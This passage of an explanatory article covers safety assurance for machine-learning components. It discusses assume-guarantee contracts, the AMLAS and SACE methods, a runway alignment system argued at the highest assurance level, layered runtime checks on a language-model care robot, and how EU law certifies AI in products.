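| The car can stop within 21 metres from 50 km/h | Test the brakes on the most slippery road in the ODD | Yes |
| Drivers understand the amber icon | Try it on a sample of drivers | Partly, because people may behave differently in a test |
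| People on the road resemble those in the test pictures | Compare the test pictures with pictures from real roads | No |

A contract would reveal that the camera had moved if someone had thought to include the camera's height. It would also reveal the braking mistake if the engineers had to state the road surface along with the stopping distance.

The last assumption is the hardest to deal with. The National Academies committee concludes that the validity of learned components depends on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, particularly for detectors of unfamiliar inputs and of departures from the operational design domain (ODD). Tests of these detectors are valid only if the unfamiliar objects the testers know about are representative of those the car will meet.

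The contract guarantees nothing if assumption A is false. For example, if the supplier's contract assumes that people on the road resemble those in the test pictures, the detector could miss a man carrying a sheet of cardboard without breaching the contract, and the carmaker would have no evidence for that situation. Contracts are therefore good at catching measurable mismatches between parts, but they protect much less well against unexpected situations on the road.

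### Feedback across the boundary

Another reply is that component and system work should influence each other. AMLAS treats the system requirements as an input, but the vehicle team may not be able to set a sensible requirement until it knows what the detector can achieve. The National Academies committee suggests plotting accuracy against the amount of training data and using this learning curve to choose the accuracy target. The target balances the cost of collecting data, the error rate and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design.

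Suppose the detector's miss rate halves every time the developers collect four times as many pictures (an illustrative curve). Going from 1 miss in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would take 10,000 times as many pictures. Adding a radar and setting a looser limit for the camera could be far cheaper. The vehicle team can make that choice only if the detector's developers share their curve before anyone sets the requirement.

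Feedback can also reveal wrong requirements. A developer who asks where the 21 metres came from may discover that the calculation assumed a dry road. The committee recommends having several teams write requirements independently and comparing the results. The comparison will show if one team allowed for wet roads and another did not.

This reply is less convincing for a safety element out of context, because the supplier may finish the detector before it has a customer to talk to. Feedback is also limited to what people notice. In the prostate cancer project, the new hazard was noticed only during deployment.

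### SACE: a method for the whole system

The York team's own answer is a companion method for the level above. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, give engineers a way to support the assumption that AMLAS leaves open. The method first appeared in 2022, and version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises its verification stage. It has eight stages:

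1. Define what the system may do by itself and where it will operate.
2. Find scenarios in which its decisions could cause harm.
3. Specify how the system must behave to prevent that harm.
4. Turn this behaviour into safety requirements.
5. Show that the design preserves the requirements at each level of detail.
6. Find the hazardous failures that each level of the design could introduce, and deal with them.
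7. Show that the system recognises when it is leaving its operating context, and that it stays safe during the transition and outside.
8. Verify the subsystems and the complete system.

Engineers who follow these stages could find each mistake in the braking car. They would list heavy rain in stage 1 and could notice in stage 4 that the stopping distance ignores it. They would review the camera's new position in stage 5 because it is a design change. The amber icon belongs in stage 7, which covers cases where a person takes over. But engineers still need the relevant knowledge, and one who has forgotten about wet roads can complete all eight stages without considering them.

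SACE and AMLAS connect at the subsystem level. For the car, engineers could use SACE to derive a requirement that the perception subsystem must detect a person by the time they are 28 metres away. In stage 1 of AMLAS, they would then decide how much of that requirement the learned detector must meet. If a radar provides redundancy, the detector's share can be smaller.

SACE also has a boundary, but it is further out. The top claim in its argument is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, but the method covers only work done before release, and engineers have to define "sufficiently safe" themselves. It also leaves out legal and ethical questions and groups of systems that work together, so a city full of braking cars that react to each other would need a further analysis.

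### A runway system at level A

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, tested the limits of a component-level argument when a failure could be catastrophic. The FAA sponsored the study and published it in July 2026, but it is not FAA policy. The system is hypothetical, and the team assumed level A, two levels above the limit in the draft of ED-324, to test the argument on the hardest case.

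The system keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. It has one camera on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera has its own perception unit, in which a filter rejects unsuitable images and a neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line. A flight management system receives the three sets of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

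The argument uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to existing standards for software that does not fit them. Developers have to show that their product has three properties:

- Intent: the written requirements correctly and completely describe what people want from the product.
- Correctness: the product meets those requirements in foreseeable operating conditions.
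- Innocuity: any part of the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable impact.

Innocuity is difficult to show for a neural network because its individual parts cannot be traced to requirements. The method therefore requires developers to list every way the component could contribute to a hazard and to find a requirement that deals with each one. For example, the component could give a wrong answer for an ordinary picture that was not in the training data. It cannot detect this mistake, so the requirement has to apply to another part of the aircraft. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three sets of estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

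Paul and colleagues limit their argument to the filter and the network, but to complete it they had to place a requirement on the flight management system, which is outside both. For Innocuity, developers only have to show that a suitable requirement exists. Other engineers verify that the flight management system meets it, using either conventional standards or the Overarching Properties. This assume-guarantee arrangement suggests that a component-level argument for a critical function needs at least some claims about the surrounding system.

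The requirement in the example would not catch every error, because the system announces nothing if two or all three networks agree on the same wrong position. Three networks trained on the team's data could easily be wrong together at night, when the tested network's squared error was four to six times as high as in other conditions. The team used a public set of about 180,000 simulated training pictures, all from one runway and from a camera on the right wing, although the design also has cameras on the nose and left wing.

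The study provides the structure of an argument, but most of the evidence is still missing. The team acknowledges that it is hard to prove that developers have found every failure condition of a real-world system. The study also leaves open how to estimate a neural network's failure probability, which an assessor would need to judge a catastrophic failure condition against the limit of about one in a billion flight hours.

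### Three contracts for a language-model agent

In their May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues apply contracts to agents that plan with a language model and then act through software tools or a robot. They argue that no single check can make such an agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times.

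Their example is a care robot. A caregiver tells it to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The plan then passes through three layers of checks:

- The user layer compares the plan with the instruction and the rules before the robot observes its surroundings. It would reject a visit during a rest period.
- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are within the ODD. If a clinical procedure is under way in room 15, it blocks that visit.
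- The functional layer checks the robot's movements while it carries out the plan.

Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption. If U, O and F stand for the guarantees of the user, operational and functional layers, the probability that all three hold is:

P(U, O and F) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

Engineers may know only how often each guarantee holds by itself. They can then use a lower limit that does not assume independence:

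P(U, O and F) ≥ P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2

The chance that at least one of three guarantees fails is no more than the sum of their failure rates. If each guarantee holds 99 per cent of the time, all three hold at least 97 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent each, this formula gives a negative lower limit, which is useless. Keeping the overall failure rate below 1 in 10,000 by this formula would allow each layer to fail only about once in 30,000 tasks. A component that just meets the system's target therefore leaves no allowance for failures in the other parts.

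Bensalem and colleagues support their case with a benchmark in which none of 16 agents reached a safety score of 60 per cent. The agents scored much lower on behaviour (30.4 per cent) than on content (68.4 per cent). Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not prove their argument, and the benchmark did not test their design. Their claim that three layers are necessary is also weaker than the title suggests, because they accept that one component could contain all three stages. The argument supports three kinds of check at three different times, but it does not settle how many separate objects an assessor should certify.

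The calculation also needs reliable probabilities. Steps within one task depend on each other, so engineers cannot count them as independent tests. Conditions can change after deployment, and several agents may interact. The paper lists all three as open problems.

### What EU law certifies

EU law places the boundary differently for different products. Under the AI Act of 2024, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product's own rules require an independent assessment. A safety component performs a safety function, or would endanger people or property if it failed. For a medical device, the assessor checks the AI requirements while assessing the device, so the AI inside it does not normally need a separate certificate.

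The AI Act lists cars and aircraft separately, and its high-risk requirements do not apply to them directly. The EU must still take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle and aviation rules. The pedestrian detector would therefore come under vehicle approval and would not get its own AI Act certificate.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU postponed the high-risk duties through amendments that took effect on 27 July. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

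The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closer to certifying the AI component itself. Under the regulation, a safety component sold separately counts as a product in its own right, even if it is only software. An independent body must assess such a component if it uses machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to ensure a safety function. If the manufacturer builds such a system into a machine instead, the independent body assesses the machine, but only with respect to that system. A frozen model does not clearly fit "self-evolving", so manufacturers may disagree about whether the rule covers theirs.

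The 2024 text of the AI Act also applied its high-risk requirements directly to machinery, and manufacturers should check the amended Act to see how the two laws now overlap. Whichever route applies, the machine's manufacturer must still assess the risks of the whole machine. If a factory robot uses a separately certified detector to stop for people, the robot's manufacturer must still check where the camera is, how quickly the arm can stop and whether workers understand the warning light.
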